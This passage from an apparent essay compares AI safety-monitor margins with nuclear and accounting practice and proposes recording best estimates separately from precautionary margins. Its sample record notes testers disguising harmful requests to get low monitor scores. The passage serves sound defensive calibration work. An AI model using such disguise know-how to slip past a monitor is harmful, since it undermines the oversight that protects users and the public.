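To break the loop, the company can have people label a random sample of blocked requests without seeing the monitor's scores. If they check 200 and find 4 harmful, the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below 5%, which rules out the inflated 10%. Reviewers can still misjudge a request because they see only what the user wrote. A fallback gives them more evidence than a refusal, since the conversation continues and later messages may show what the user wanted.

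Where a mistake would do little harm, the company can also let through a random 2% of the requests, or 20 a week, and count each one as 50 in the new training data. If 2% of the requests are actually harmful, the company would answer a harmful one about every two and a half weeks. That would be unacceptable for questions about pathogens, so there the company would have to rely on labelled samples and test cases.

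### How nuclear regulators reduced a margin

A margin that makes sense when people know little should shrink as they learn more. US nuclear regulators made such a change in 1988. Every reactor has an emergency system to cool the core if it loses its normal coolant. Since 1974, regulators had required operators to use deliberately cautious calculations to show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F in such an accident. Later research showed that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (1988), the old method unnecessarily restricted some reactors and could lead to worse designs and operating procedures.

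The new rule allowed realistic calculations if operators estimated the uncertainty and showed that the temperature was very unlikely to exceed the limit. The regulators considered the 95th percentile adequate for showing this. For example, an operator with a best estimate of 1,600°F and a 95th percentile of 1,900°F would compare 1,900°F with the unchanged limit of 2,200°F. Operators who didn't need the extra room below the limit could keep using the old method. The current regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US federal rules, still allows both methods.

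One critic said there was nothing wrong with large margins. The regulators replied that the margins had served the public well when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them afterwards could use up resources that would do more for safety elsewhere.

The regulators also took care that cautious errors didn't hide dangerous ones. Operators have to report large errors in either direction, and the sizes of the errors are added together even when their effects offset each other. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 30°F, the net change is only 10°F, but the total is 70°F. That is above the 50°F limit, so the operator has to report it within 30 days. The regulators also knew that one approved formula for heat transfer could make the core look cooler than it would be. They let operators keep using it in existing models because the rest of the calculation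 was so cautious, but only until an operator made changes that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. Part of the margin was already covering a known error, so removing the margin without fixing the formula would have been dangerous.

An AI company can't copy this directly. The regulators had many years of experiments on a physical process that doesn't adapt to safeguards. Users can rephrase their requests, and a new model may arrive within months, so evidence for a smaller margin goes out of date much sooner.

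### How accountants redefined prudence

Unquantified caution has caused problems in accounting. Until 2010, the international accounting framework called on firms to exercise prudence, which meant taking care not to overstate assets or understate liabilities. It also forbade them to deliberately understate assets or overstate liabilities. Standard-setters removed the word "prudence" that year because they thought it would bias the accounts even with this prohibition, and because overstating costs in one year can inflate profit in a later one. For example, a firm that books 600,000 for repairs it expects to cost 400,000 can add the extra 200,000 to a later year's profit.

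The removal caused confusion. When the standard-setters asked for comments on the framework, many people wanted prudence back, but the IFRS Foundation recorded at least eight different ideas of what it meant. Some wanted only ordinary care under uncertainty, while others wanted firms to leave out all unrealised gains. A 2016 paper from the IFRS Foundation distinguished "cautious prudence", which requires equal care with gains and losses, from "asymmetric prudence", which treats losses more strictly. The 2018 framework restored the word only in the sense of cautious prudence.

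Disclosure Hub's *The IASB’s conceptual framework* (2018) describes the proposed paragraph on prudence as saying "just about nothing", since it merely tells firms not to overstate or understate anything. But the paragraph does make clear that a firm can't cite prudence as a reason to report more than its best estimate. AI developers have a similar problem when they call a rating "precautionary" without saying how much caution raised it. If a developer rates one model "high risk, as a precaution" and the next "moderate risk", readers can't tell whether the second model is safer or the developer has become less cautious.

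### Keeping two figures

A company that has to inflate a risk estimate can limit the damage by also keeping a best estimate that anyone may use, and by using the inflated figure for only one purpose.

1. Record the best estimate and the margin separately, as for a capability test, and add the range of plausible values. Where people will add or multiply the figures, use the mean as the best estimate, because the median can be much too low.
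2. Apply the margin once, when making the decision. Teams that supply inputs should pass on best estimates and ranges without adding margins of their own.
3. Name the person responsible for the margin and write down the reason for it. The Safety Case Forum warns that people sometimes cite the same margin in response to one problem after another, until they have used it all up. The record should therefore list every problem that the margin is already covering.
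4. Test calibration on the best estimate, and include a sample of the blocked requests. Mark the requests that only the margin caused the system to block, and never use a block as a label for training.
5. Set a date or a finding that will shrink the margin. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, the date should trigger a review instead of removing the margin automatically.

The National Academies appendix argues against adding margins late. Managers who receive only a central estimate don't know what they need to guard against, and a standard multiplier would be far too cautious for some risks and not cautious enough for others. This is a good objection to passing on the central estimate alone, so the range has to go with it.

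The Safety Case Forum suggests using cautious values for about two inputs and mean values for the rest if nobody can simulate the combined uncertainty. In the five-factor example, this gives an estimate 120 times the median, at about the 98th percentile. Using a cautious value for only one input gives an estimate 38 times the median, close to the true 95th percentile of 40 times the median.

Here is a record for an imaginary monitor. The company shares its blocking software, which has a 10% threshold, with other teams. It therefore inflates a copy of the monitor's risk estimate, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 2.5%.

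| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests covered | Network-scanning requests that the monitor scores at 2% |
| Correction | × 1.5, because reviewers found 30 harmful requests in a random 1,000 |
| Best estimate | 3% (95% interval: 2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Margin | × 4 |
| Decision figure | 12%, used only to choose between a normal answer and the fallback model |
| Implied trade-off | A missed harmful request is 39 times as bad as a false alarm |
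| Reason | Testers disguised harmful requests so that they scored about 2% |
| Also covering | A new scanning tool that the monitor has not seen in training |
| Owner | Head of cybersecurity safeguards |
| Calibration check | Each month, people label 200 of the blocked requests without seeing the scores |
| Reduce to × 2 when | The retrained monitor catches the disguised requests and has learned the new tool |
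| Review date | 1 March 2027 |

A manager deciding how many investigators to hire should use the 3% figure. Once the margin falls to × 2, the decision figure is 6%, which is below the threshold, so these users get a normal answer again.
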